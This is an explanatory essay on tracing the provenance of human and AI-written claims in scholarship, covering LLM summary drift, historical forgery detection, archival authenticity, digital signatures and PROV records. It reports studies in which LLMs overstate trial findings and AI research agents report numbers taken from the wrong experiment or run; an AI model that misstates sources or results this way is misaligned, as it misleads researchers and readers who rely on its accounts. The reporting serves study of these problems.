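# Tracking the provenance of human and AI-generated claims in the scholarly record

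## Provenance and the scholarly record

Provenance is the documented origin of a claim or document, together with what people or machines later did to it. Dealers trace the provenance of paintings, archivists trace letters and files, and computer scientists trace data. Scholars have mostly relied on footnotes, reference lists and named authors, assuming that whoever wrote a sentence can explain where it came from. That assumption has weakened because large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to generate more of it by prediction, now write, edit or translate part of what journals, preprint servers, archives and encyclopedias hold, and usually nobody records which part.

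The *scholarly record* is the published and archived body of papers, preprints, data, reference works and corrections on which research builds. The librarian Ross Atkinson described it in 1990 as "that stable body of graphic information, upon which each discipline bases its discussions". In *The Evolving Scholarly Record*, Lavoie, Childress and colleagues (2014) quoted him with approval but found the definition hard to apply, since a publisher, a library and a candidate for tenure would each draw the boundary differently. They put published outcomes at the centre, surrounded by material from the research process (methods, data sets, early discussion) and material that follows publication (corrections, reviews, summaries for new audiences). According to *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (Jiomekong, McGinty and colleagues, 2026), the record contains more than 200 million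 papers and grows by about three million each year.

In a hypothetical example, a review article, which surveys earlier studies instead of reporting a new one, contains the words "the drug halves the risk of heart attack" and cites a clinical trial. The review's author never read the trial paper closely, but worked from a summary she had requested from an LLM.

### Claims, wording and trust

A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false, as distinct from its wording. A translation of "the drug halved the risk" can change every word and still make the same claim. Changing only "halved" to "halves" makes a different claim, because the sentence is then about patients in general rather than the patients in one trial. *Underspecified Scientific Claims in Nanopublications* (Kuhn and Krauthammer, 2012) drew a related distinction between data, which researchers observe, and claims, which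 they reach by generalising from data.

A nanopublication is a small machine-readable file built around one statement. *Nanopublications* (2018) describes how the format separates the assertion from its provenance (how somebody found it out) and from the provenance of the file itself (who made the file, and how). The events behind one of its examples, about a bird's diet, span decades, from the recorded interaction to its publication as a nanopublication. A single "source" field would not distinguish them.

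Wording also signals how sure a writer is. Following the linguist Ken Hyland, Thelwall's *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) separates epistemic certainty (how well the evidence supports a claim), linguistic certainty (how strongly the text states it) and social certainty (how far other researchers accept it). An editor who deletes "may" from the drug sentence raises its linguistic certainty without changing its epistemic certainty.

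Archivists have their own vocabulary for trust, and InterPARES, an international project on preserving digital records, has collected it in a dictionary. Under InterPARES Trust's *authenticity* entry, a record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. *Reliability* is a separate quality: "the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact", in the words of InterPARES 3, an earlier phase of the project. A PDF of the trial paper may be authentic to the last comma, exactly the file that the journal issued, while the numbers in it are wrong. InterPARES Trust's *trustworthiness* entry therefore requires both qualities, and accuracy as well. (Tests of authenticity have a long history of their own.)

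*Provenance* means different things in different fields. InterPARES Trust's entry for the term first gives the archival sense, a relationship between records and the people or organisations that created, kept and used them. It also gives the World Wide Web Consortium's definition, which covers the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. The second sense is mostly the relevant one for the drug sentence, because the problem there is what happened between one text and the next.

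### Following the drug sentence back

A reader first checks whether the reference leads to a real paper, whether it is the right paper, and whether it is the current version with any correction or retraction attached. Software can produce references that look correct but are wrong. COUNTER's *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem* (2026), a workshop report from the body that sets rules for counting the use of online journals, describes a "DOI swap" problem, in which an AI system supplies a valid DOI, the permanent identifier of a paper, but links it to the wrong paper.

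Even if the reference is correct, the trial paper may state the claim more strongly in some sections than in others. Thelwall had an LLM, GPT-OSS 120B, rate on a ten-point scale how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six of the journals, all outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion was the most cautious. All eight journals came from one publisher, and he did not compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that what matters here is how an LLM interprets the text. The reader of the sentence about the drug needs to know which part of the paper it is based on, and especially whether anyone read beyond the abstract, which is often the only part outside a paywall.

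Suppose the data behind the paper come from investigators who gave the drug to 1,000 people over 60 with high blood pressure and a placebo to another 1,000. Over 26 weeks, 20 people in the drug group and 40 in the placebo group had a heart attack. The risk fell from 4% to 2%, which is a relative reduction of half but an absolute reduction of two percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 50 such patients for 26 weeks to prevent one heart attack. The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few heart attacks. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks runs from about 0.29 to 0.85, which means the data are compatible with anything from a 71% cut to a 15% cut. And if 15 people dropped out of the drug group and had heart attacks that nobody recorded, the true count is 35 against 40, and most of the effect disappears. A reader therefore needs the counts, the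 length of follow-up, the kind of patient and the number of dropouts, none of which the word "halves" conveys.

An LLM summary can also omit the limits of a claim. Suppose a trial's abstract reports that adults over 60 with high blood pressure had half as many heart attacks on a drug as on placebo over 26 weeks, and an LLM summarizes this as "the drug halves the risk of heart attack". Real cases are similar. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

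Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category without any quantity, put a result in the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, rising to 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 31 and 24. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test whether the broader conclusions were false, and some changes of tense are harmless. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The types of drift are a more durable finding. The drug sentence shows two of them, since its summary changed "halved" to "halves" and left out the patients over 60.

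So the reader needs to know that a summary was used and to see the text it replaced. The citation doesn't help with either, because it links the review directly to the trial, as though the author had taken the claim from the trial herself.

### Five questions that people run together

| Term | Question | In the case of the drug sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who gets credit? | The trial's investigators |
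| Citation | What does the text point to? | The trial paper |
| Provenance | Where did the claim come from, and by what route? | Patient data, trial abstract, LLM summary, review |
| Detection | What can one infer about origin afterwards? | Whether the review's style suggests an LLM |
| Verification | Is the claim true? | Whether the drug halves the risk, and for whom |

In June 2026 Todd Carpenter, who heads the US standards organisation NISO, complained on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that people use terms such as attribution, citation and provenance interchangeably. His example was the line about standing on the shoulders of giants. Crediting it to Newton is attribution. A citation gives the 1675 letter to Robert Hooke and the page of the printed correspondence. The provenance of the phrase goes back further, to variants from the twelfth century. Carpenter also pointed out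 that some AI tools generate a statement first and add citations afterwards. Such a citation may be apt, but it is a later justification rather than the source of the claim.

Provenance and verification are harder to keep apart. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by AI research agents, which are LLM-based systems that run experiments and write them up. Of the numbers that lacked support, about four in five appeared in the agent's own files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for the number would have passed 87 to 95% of these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the context, and human annotators agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it left about three quarters of the claims uncertified, and annotators could trace most of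 those as well, so a checker's failure to trace a number is weak evidence that the number is false. A fully traced number can also be wrong, because the experiment behind it may be a bad one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) accordingly treats validity checking as a layer separate from the record of production.

If nobody recorded where a text came from, readers can only try to detect whether an AI system wrote it. An AI-text detector, a program that infers this from style, might correctly flag the review, but the reader would still not know which trial the claim came from or whether the drug works.

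### Why a language model keeps no record of its sources

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

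The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn earlier tokens into these probabilities. Modern LLMs typically use a design called the transformer, and developers train them on extremely large collections of text and code, as Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*. In training, an algorithm takes a stretch of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. A paper about the drug changes the same weights as millions of other documents, and the weights don't record which document caused which change. When the model later produces "the drug halves the risk", it has no entry linking that claim to a source. An LLM can also pass on a person's idea without credit for the same reason.

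Participants in COUNTER's workshops broadly agreed that tracing output to sources inside a base model is "currently intractable", because of the scale of the computation and because companies keep their training data private. These obstacles are practical, and someone with the data and enough computing power could estimate how a sentence would change if training had skipped a given paper. But that would measure influence, which would probably be spread thinly over many documents, so a reader who wants to know where the claim came from would still have no single source to consult.

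Provenance is easier to track when a system fetches sources while it answers. Carpenter, Mellins-Cohen and Westin (2026), in *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy*, distinguish the use of a paper in training from its use at the time of a query, and see the second as the practical place to attach provenance. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the model's input, so it can log them. The log records what the input contained, but not whether the output was faithful to it. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave three LLMs the records of clinical trials and instructed them to add nothing. In the 51 cases scored, unsupported claims were the worst problem, with a mean of 1.55 on a scale where 3 means full faithfulness. The sample was small and had only one annotator, but the source was in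 the input each time.

### From grammar correction to generated papers

The LLM's part in the drug review could have been larger or smaller. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the STM Association, a trade body of academic publishers, sorts AI use into nine classes. The first is correcting language. Later classes include drafting, translation, tidying the presentation of data or code, making illustrations and graphs, and suggesting references. The ninth is presenting generated content as though it were original research data. The association's 2023 guidelines recommended requiring no disclosure for the first class and banning the last.

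The classification covers the drug summary if the author pasted it into her review, because that counts as drafting. If she only read it and then wrote her own sentence, it counts as part of the research process, which the classification leaves out. An author could therefore follow every rule that a publisher built on these nine classes and still not declare the step that changed the claim.

*AI-assisted text* is text that a person wrote or directed and an AI system edited, translated or partly drafted. *AI-generated text* is worded by an AI system, with little or no human rewriting. The most extreme cases are whole papers, like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined. For these, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a rule that few reviews by human authors would meet: every factual statement should trace to a publication, a dataset, a recorded experiment, an executable analysis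 or a formally verified deduction.

AI involvement varies along more than one dimension, however. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that a passage may be AI-generated but fully reviewed, or easy to trace but poorly checked, and that AI may have shaped an argument without supplying any of its sentences. He proposes describing each passage by its form, how it came about and how someone evaluated it, with intent, control and traceability as optional additions. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly separates words from ideas, and reports that the origin of an insight leaves its own detectable traces.

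*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, is a good example of mixed provenance. Its author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could identify an AI-written essay with certainty. The model connected the question to statistical hypothesis testing, suggested structures and literature, and generated parts of early drafts. The author then checked the literature, rejected some claims, corrected the mathematics and reorganised the argument. A list of these exchanges would describe the paper's provenance well, but labelling it either "human" or "AI" would be inaccurate.

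### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No single method answers all of a reader's questions about the drug sentence. Historical practice shows how institutions decided whether a document was genuine when they could not question its maker. Technical specifications describe what a signed chain of custody would guarantee if everyone along the way used it. Mathematics sets limits, such as how well any detector can separate human from machine text under stated assumptions, or how long a text must be before a watermark (a statistical signal added as a model generates text) becomes detectable.

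Measurements across many thousands of papers can estimate how much of the literature was written or edited with LLMs, but not whether this review was. Audits compare authors' declarations with other evidence, so errors in that evidence carry over into the results. A case history can trace in detail how one false claim was published and later removed, but it can't show how common such claims are. Field observation, for instance of encyclopedia editors, shows how people handle suspect text when no tool gives a firm answer. Establishing causes requires experiments, such as training one model on human text and another on generated text, or telling only some readers that an AI system wrote what they are reading. Philosophical argument is needed to address whether a reader who believes the drug sentence because an LLM stated it has formed that belief for themselves.

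## Historical practice in judging documents genuine

According to Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989), ancient law treated a document as authentic if it was stored in a temple, treasury, public office or archive. People exploited this by depositing forgeries, which then passed as genuine. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's lawyers responded with practical rules for detecting forgeries, and popes later added their own. But these rules covered only the outward form of documents that imperial and papal offices were issuing at the time, so they didn't help in judging the charters, supposedly several centuries old, on which rulers and churchmen often based their claims.

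### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous of these was the Donation of Constantine, in which the fourth-century emperor grants Rome, Italy and the western provinces to Pope Sylvester and his successors. Christopher Coleman, in the introduction to his 1922 translation, *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine*, dates the forgery to soon after the middle of the eighth century and tentatively places it in the papal chancery, which drew up the pope's documents. At least ten popes cited it, and hardly anyone doubted it between the ninth century and the fifteenth.

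Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, argued in 1440 that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. His employer, King Alfonso of Aragon, was fighting the pope over Italian territory, so Valla was not a neutral examiner. The churchman Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same points about seven years earlier. Valla knew the text from a collection of church law and had no original to inspect, so he couldn't examine ink, parchment or handwriting. He had to rely on the wording and on the lack of corroborating evidence.

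Much of Valla's case concerns language. The forger has Constantine decree the gift "together with all our satraps", and Valla had never read of a Roman official with that Persian title. (Coleman notes that Rome did use it for high officials later, in the middle of the eighth century.) Valla also objected to the formulae. The curse on anyone who breaks the grant threatens hellfire, which struck him as the work of a priest rather than an emperor. The closing clause contains the word "given", which belonged on letters because a courier had to deliver them. The forger also has Constantine describe laying the finished page over the body of St Peter, which could only have happened after the page was written.

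The grant's dates were also suspect. Constantine supposedly made it within days of his baptism, yet it ranks Constantinople among the great patriarchal sees and later describes him as still planning to build the city. The dating clause names him and one Gallicanus as consuls together, each for the fourth time, a coincidence that Valla found strange in itself.

Valla also argued from missing evidence. He expected a gift this large to be attested by "gold seals, marble inscriptions, a thousand authors", but his opponents had only one unknown copyist. They could name no witness or historian who described Sylvester taking possession, appointing governors or losing the West again. Valla owned many gold coins of Constantine and later emperors, but nobody had reported a coin that a pope struck as ruler of Rome in those years.

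Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A lack of records proves little after a thousand years, though the coins help, because whoever governed Rome had to issue them. Pearse (2001), who checked Valla's arguments one by one as an amateur in *The Donation of Constantine*, points out that a corrupt text could explain the mention of satraps. It could hardly explain all the anomalies at once.

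Valla also made mistakes. He quoted a letter of Pope Melchiades against the Donation, but that letter is also a forgery. He mocked the forger for using *seu*, classical Latin for "or", where the sense called for "and", without realising that eighth-century writers often used it that way. Later scholars used such habits of vocabulary to trace the Donation to the chancery of Pope Paul I (757–767). A forger's slips can therefore show where and when he worked, if scholars have enough dated texts to compare.

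### Mabillon and the comparison of charters

Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, had original documents to examine, which Valla did not. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck had published principles for judging old parchments and used them to reject a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, mistakenly according to Duranti. His verdict cast suspicion on all the royal charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which the Benedictines of Saint-Denis held, and Mabillon replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. The title gave *diplomatics* its name, from *diploma*, originally a folded document. Mabillon's aim, as quoted in MacNeil's *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* (2004), was to establish "certain and accurate terms and rules" for telling authentic documents from spurious ones.

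Mabillon sorted about 200 documents into groups. He examined their material, ink, script, punctuation, abbreviations, language, formulae, signatures, seals, special signs and chancery clerks' notes. From these he worked out what a correct document looked like at a particular time and place. He printed facsimiles with his reasons, which let readers check his conclusions.

This method is somewhat circular, because Mabillon inferred the rules from documents he already took to be genuine. A good enough forgery among them would have become part of the standard. Like Valla, he also had an interest in the outcome, because his order's charters were in question.

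The historical record as a whole has a worse gap, because historians know only the forgeries that survived and were exposed. Even the Donation, which was clumsy by Valla's standards, passed as genuine for some six centuries. Nobody can count the forgeries good enough to escape detection, or the genuine charters that owners threw away after a wrong verdict, so the error rate of these tests can't be calculated.

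### The method step by step

In the nineteenth century, scholars began to ask more about the office that produced a document. Julius Ficker noticed charters whose date didn't fit the place of issue, and explained the mismatch by distinguishing when a ruler acted from when a clerk wrote the act down. Theodor von Sickel compared charters from a single chancery. Both judged a document by reconstructing how people had produced it.

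In the fifth article of her series *Diplomatics*, Duranti (1991) sets out the resulting order of work and applies it to a United States patent from March 1898.

1. **External form.** The examiner looks at the features that are visible before anyone reads for content: material, script and layout, style of language, special signs, seals and later annotations. Only an original has all of these. Duranti was working from a reproduction of the patent, so she had to leave most of this step out.
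2. **Internal form.** A formal document has an opening (the *protocol*), which usually gives people, date and subject, then a *text* with the reasons and the act itself, and a close (the *eschatocol*) with the signatures. In the patent, the United States addresses everyone whom the document may reach. "Whereas" introduces the circumstances, "Now therefore" introduces the grant, and two officials sign.
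3. **Persons.** The examiner asks who had the power to act, who composed the wording, who received it and who countersigned or witnessed it. Here the author is the United States, and an inventor in Vancouver, Reinhard Hoffmeister, receives the grant. The Assistant Secretary of the Interior counts as the writer and the Commissioner of Patents as countersigner.
4. **Procedure.** The examiner works out what kind of act it was and which stage of the business produced the document. A patent comes at the end of a long procedure, so there should be earlier papers, such as an application. A forger who wants to survive this step has to supply those as well.

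### An authentic document can be false

A document can pass all four steps and still contain false statements. Duranti separates three independent kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has guaranteed it. It is diplomatically authentic if its makers followed the practice of the time and place and the right people signed it. It is historically authentic if what it reports is true.

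Her modern example is a birth certificate on which a clerk has accidentally entered the wrong date. It is legally and diplomatically genuine because the right office issued it in the right form, but it is historically false. Conversely, medieval owners who lost their deeds to fire or war sometimes forged new ones with the same contents and counterfeit seals, which would fail any test of form even though the rights they described were real.

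The second case has a modern counterpart. A researcher who has lost her laboratory notebook could ask an LLM to reconstruct it from her published results. Even if every number in the new notebook were right, it would be a false record, because a reader would take it as evidence of what she wrote at the bench, when it is only evidence of what she later published.

### Why context is evidence

Archivists protect the evidence around a document as well as the document itself. A *fonds* is all the records that one person or organisation made or received, and kept, in the course of its activities. *Respect des fonds*, a principle the French interior ministry laid down in 1841, means keeping those records together and separate from anyone else's. *Original order*, which the Prussian state archives adopted in 1881, means leaving the records as their creator arranged them. *Unbroken custody*, which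 the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson made central to his 1922 manual, means that responsible keepers held the records without a gap.

The three principles preserve connections that are hard to fake. Suppose a letter sits in a file between the letter it answers and the reply it received, and a clerk's register lists all three. A forger would also have to alter the file and the register. Moving the letter to a box of autographs removes most of this protection, even though the letter itself doesn't change.

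Context can also lead to records nobody was looking for. In the last article of her *Diplomatics* series, Duranti (1991) gives the example of copies of clinical studies in a drug company's files. The copies can direct an archivist to the research group that has the originals, and their form can show what procedure the researchers followed and point to drug tests the archivist would not have suspected. For someone checking the claim that a drug halves the risk of heart attack, an unpublished second trial could matter more than any detail of the published one.

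As in antiquity, however, custody is good evidence that a document is genuine only if the keeper controls what enters the archive. In 2005 Britain's National Archives discovered forged papers about Heinrich Himmler among its genuine files.

### Electronic records

Modern offices dropped much of the old formality, and electronic documents have no parchment or seal. Duranti argued that the underlying elements remained, because somebody still acts, somebody writes, and a procedure connects them. She treated software as part of the "script", since it determines layout and can offer clues to origin. She counted classification numbers and notes of transmission as annotations, which she considered the most relevant external feature of contemporary documents.

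The InterPARES research project's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity covers the names of the people involved, the dates, the matter and the link to other records of the same business. A record has integrity if the message it must convey is unaltered, even if the bits have changed. Some bits nearly always change, because saving, retrieving and migrating a file all move it between systems.

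An archivist may *presume* a record authentic on the strength of eight requirements. Its creator should have

- attached the identifying facts to the record,
- restricted who could create, change or destroy records,
- guarded against loss and corruption,
- guarded against ageing media and software,
- fixed the forms of document for each procedure,
- made rules about who authenticates what,
- identified the official copy where there are several, and
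- passed on the relevant documentation with the records.

The presumption that a record is authentic grows stronger the more requirements its creator met and the more fully it met them. If the presumption is too weak, the archivist has to *verify* the record, for instance by comparing it with copies elsewhere, backup tapes or a register of correspondence, or by studying the log of changes. Once the archive receives the records, it must meet all of three further requirements: keeping custody unbroken and controlling copying, documenting each reproduction and its effects, and describing the changes the records have undergone.

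A related InterPARES text calls this run of controls a "chain of preservation" and warns that the controls work only within a system and are at risk as soon as somebody takes the record out. This happens when a reader downloads a PDF from a journal and emails it to a colleague. Digital signatures are meant to keep the evidence of authenticity with the file. Duranti saw the limit of such devices in the fax machine, which can ensure that the copy matches what the sender transmitted, but not that the sender's document was genuine.

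InterPARES also tested the theory on working systems. MacNeil reports that researchers compared 22 electronic systems, such as databases for patents, student records and wills, with an ideal model of a record. Only 12 contained records in the diplomatic sense. Many of the systems held data that had no fixed form or stable content and that users could recombine. The researchers had expected particular elements of form to be strong evidence of authenticity, as in a charter, but found that they could infer little from them outside the institution concerned. The organisations relied mostly on passwords, access rights, audit trails and backups.

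The analysts worked from interviews and documentation rather than from the systems, and MacNeil admits gaps in the data. Still, the finding is important here because it predates LLMs by two decades. Even then, an electronic record's form was weak evidence that it was genuine, and the procedure and technology around the record were a better guide.

### Paradata

The current phase of the project, InterPARES Trust AI, runs from 2021 to 2026. Its aims include finding AI tools that solve pressing problems with records and working out the benefits and risks of using them (Duranti, 2025, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*). *Artificial intelligence at the service of digital archives* (Allegrezza, 2025) presents one study of whether AI can identify or rebuild the groupings to which digital records belonged.

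Using software to infer an order would be useful for a hard drive full of unsorted files, but a later historian who can't tell the inferred order from the original may treat a guess as a fact. Original order is evidence because the creator made it while doing business, whereas an inferred order is a hypothesis about the creator.

Archivists propose documenting the use of AI through *paradata*. *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability*, by Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, gives the project's definition: "information about the procedure(s) and tools used to create and process information resources", together with information about the people who carried the procedures out. Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023), in *Positioning paradata*, develop the idea into a framework for documenting AI processes in archives. They argue that AI needs this documentation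 because it brings an unfamiliar non-human agency into institutions whose accountability has always rested on people. Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, want archivists to record why, how, by whom and with what results a tool was used, for as long as they use it.

If an author relied on an LLM's summary of a drug trial, the paradata would include the model and its version, the date, the prompt, the text she supplied (the abstract alone or the whole paper), the output, and the name of whoever checked it. With these, a reader could see what the summary had left out. But paradata can be faked too, since anyone can type up a plausible log afterwards. A log that the software wrote at the time, and that the author could not edit, is much better evidence than one she supplies on request.

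### Testing an AI-drafted paper

Suppose the same author has an LLM draft her whole review, and a journal publishes it under her name. An examiner who follows the four steps learns almost nothing about who wrote it from the first two. The publisher's typesetting software gives every accepted manuscript the same external form. The internal form is as conventional as a charter's, with the title, authors and dates at the top, the argument in the middle, and the declarations and references at the end. LLMs can reproduce these conventions in seconds.

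Valla could show that the Donation of Constantine was forged because its eighth-century forger could not write like a fourth-century clerk. Tests of form worked as long as good imitation took rare knowledge, which kept the number of capable forgers small. They were never a complete defence, since a chancery's own clerks could always forge its documents well. An LLM can imitate the standard prose of a medical review because it was trained on a large amount of writing from the field.

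The third step concerns persons. InterPARES distinguishes the author, who has the authority to issue a record or in whose name it is issued, from the writer, who has the authority and capacity to articulate its content. Kings rarely wrote their own charters, and nobody called the charters forgeries for that reason. By the same logic, a paper that an LLM drafted and a real scholar approved and submitted is authentically hers. The analogy fails on responsibility, because a royal clerk held an office and could answer for his wording, and an LLM can't. Duranti noted in 1991 that communications with an expert system (an early kind of AI program) would count as transactions if the law recognised the system as a person. Until the law recognises LLMs as persons, the named author has to answer for every sentence. An examiner can at least confirm with the author's university that she exists, and with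 her that she submitted the paper.

The old method is still strongest when it checks procedure. A clinical trial should have a registry entry made before the first patient enrolled, an ethics committee's approval, patient data and a submission history at the journal, all held by different institutions. An LLM can forge a convincing letter of approval in seconds, but the committee's own register would have no matching entry. Asking an archive whether it holds a cited file likewise exposes references to files that never existed. A review article is harder to check this way because most of its traces (searches, reading notes, drafts) stay with the author, who could have an LLM produce them later.

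| Feature | What it could show about a charter | What it can show about an AI-drafted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language and formulae | Whether the writer knew the usage of the period | Very little, because an LLM can imitate the usage |
| Script, ink and layout | The office and the period | Very little, because the publisher's software sets the page |
| Seals and signatures | Who authorised it | Who approved it, if the signer confirms |
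| Dates | Whether the act was possible then and there | Whether the study fits registries and file histories |
| Witnesses | Whether others saw the act | Whether co-authors, committees and data archives confirm the work |
| File and custody | Which business produced it | How the text came about, if drafts and logs survive in independent hands |

The tests that still work are slow. A reader can judge a paper's style at a glance, but an ethics committee may take weeks to answer a letter, and easier drafting increases the number of papers that need checking. Even a complete set of answers would not show whether the drug halves the risk for everyone.

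## Technical records of custody and what they guarantee

A court deciding whether a hard drive is the one the police seized has much the same problem as an archivist. In US federal courts, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. Witnesses can testify about its custody, each explaining where they got the item, what they did with it and whom they gave it to. Alternatively, an expert can examine it, for instance by comparing its handwriting with a specimen the court already accepts as genuine. Digital provenance records mostly imitate the testimony about custody.

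Lampley's *Something Old and Something New* describes amendments, in force since December 2017, that let a written certificate replace a live witness for some electronic evidence. A qualified person can certify that a copy of a file is identical to the original. According to the drafting committee's notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), a certificate can establish that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer, but the other side may still argue that its figures are unreliable. Likewise, a defendant can accept that files came from his hard drive but deny that he put them there.

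The same amendments narrowed an old rule that let courts accept statements in authentic-looking documents as evidence that those statements were true, once the documents were 20 years old. The rule now covers only documents from before 1998, because the committee feared that masses of unreliable electronic files would soon reach that age.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

People usually certify a copy by comparing hashes. A *cryptographic hash* is a number of fixed length that software computes from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end of the sentence, it begins ef537f25.

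The hash function has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, or about $10^{77}$, so two different files will almost never share one by accident. If the function has no weakness, a fraudster would need about $2^{256}$ attempts to find a different file with the same hash as a published one. A fraudster who prepares both files in advance would need only about $2^{128}$, which is still far too many to be practical. In 2004, researchers produced pairs of different files with the same hash under MD5, a weaker function.

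Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not who made them or when. A forger who edits a file can also compute a new hash for it, so readers need to get the original hash from a source the forger could not change. Hashing is stricter than InterPARES's test of integrity, because converting a Word file to a PDF changes the hash even if every word stays the same.

A *digital signature* links a hash to whoever holds a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, one of the older methods, the public key consists of two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and the private key is a third number, $d$. To sign a hash $h$, software computes

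$$s = h^d \bmod n$$

and anyone can check the signature by testing whether $s^e \bmod n$ equals $h$. Take the toy values $n=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$, and a hash of 4. The signature is $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$, and the check gives $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$, as it should. If someone edits the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and fails. The obvious way to forge a signature is to factor $n$ and work out $d$, which is easy for 33 and far harder for numbers with 600 digits or more.

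The reader also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate that links the public key to a name, so the reader has to trust the authority as well.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. That person is normally the named signer, but could be someone who stole the key. The signature doesn't show that the content is true, since a laboratory can sign invented data. It also doesn't show how the content was produced. An author's signature on a review is equally valid whether she wrote the text herself or pasted it from an LLM.

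A *trusted timestamp* is an independent party's signed proof that a file existed by a certain time. The author sends the file's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the file's contents, and the file may be much older than the timestamp. Researchers can use a timestamp to show that they had an analysis plan before they had results, but not that it was their only plan, since they could have timestamped ten and published the one that gave the result they wanted.

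### PROV and a worked example

PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, offers a standard way to describe how a file was made, which none of these tools does. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing whose history matters, such as a PDF, a number or a chart. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

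Suppose a team is pooling trials of the heart drug from the earlier example. It has an LLM read the trial paper and extract the number of heart attacks in the drug group, which was 20 out of 1,000, compared with 40 out of 1,000 on placebo. A short PROV record of that number might look like this:

```
entity(ex:paper,  [ex:sha256="4c1f..."])
entity(ex:count,  [prov:label="heart attacks, drug group",
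                   prov:value="20"])
entity(ex:pooled, [prov:label="pooled risk ratio",
                   prov:value="0.67"])

activity(ex:extraction, 2026-03-02T10:14:00, 2026-03-02T10:15:00)
activity(ex:pooling,    2026-03-09T16:30:00, 2026-03-09T16:31:00)

agent(ex:model,    [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(ex:reviewer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

used(ex:extraction, ex:paper, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:count, ex:extraction, -)
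wasDerivedFrom(ex:count, ex:paper)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:extraction, ex:model, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:model, ex:reviewer)

used(ex:pooling, ex:count, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:pooled, ex:pooling, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:pooling, ex:reviewer, -)
```

The first three relations connect the count to the paper through the extraction. The next two identify the model and the person it worked for, and the last three connect the count to the pooled result. A fuller record would include the model's version, the prompt and the table that contained the count.

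The pooled risk ratio of 0.67 combines this trial with a second, in which 40 of 1,500 people on the drug and 50 of 1,500 on placebo had heart attacks. The team averages the logarithms of the two risk ratios, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.93, so the drug appears to work.

Then the first trial's investigators discover that 15 people who dropped out of the drug group also had heart attacks, and the journal issues a corrected paper with a count of 35. Recalculating with 35 gives a pooled ratio of 0.83 and an interval from 0.62 to 1.13, which is consistent with the drug having no effect. A reader who notices the discrepancy can hash both versions of the paper. If the old version matches the hash in the record, the model correctly read an outdated file, and the team should check whether its other papers have been corrected.

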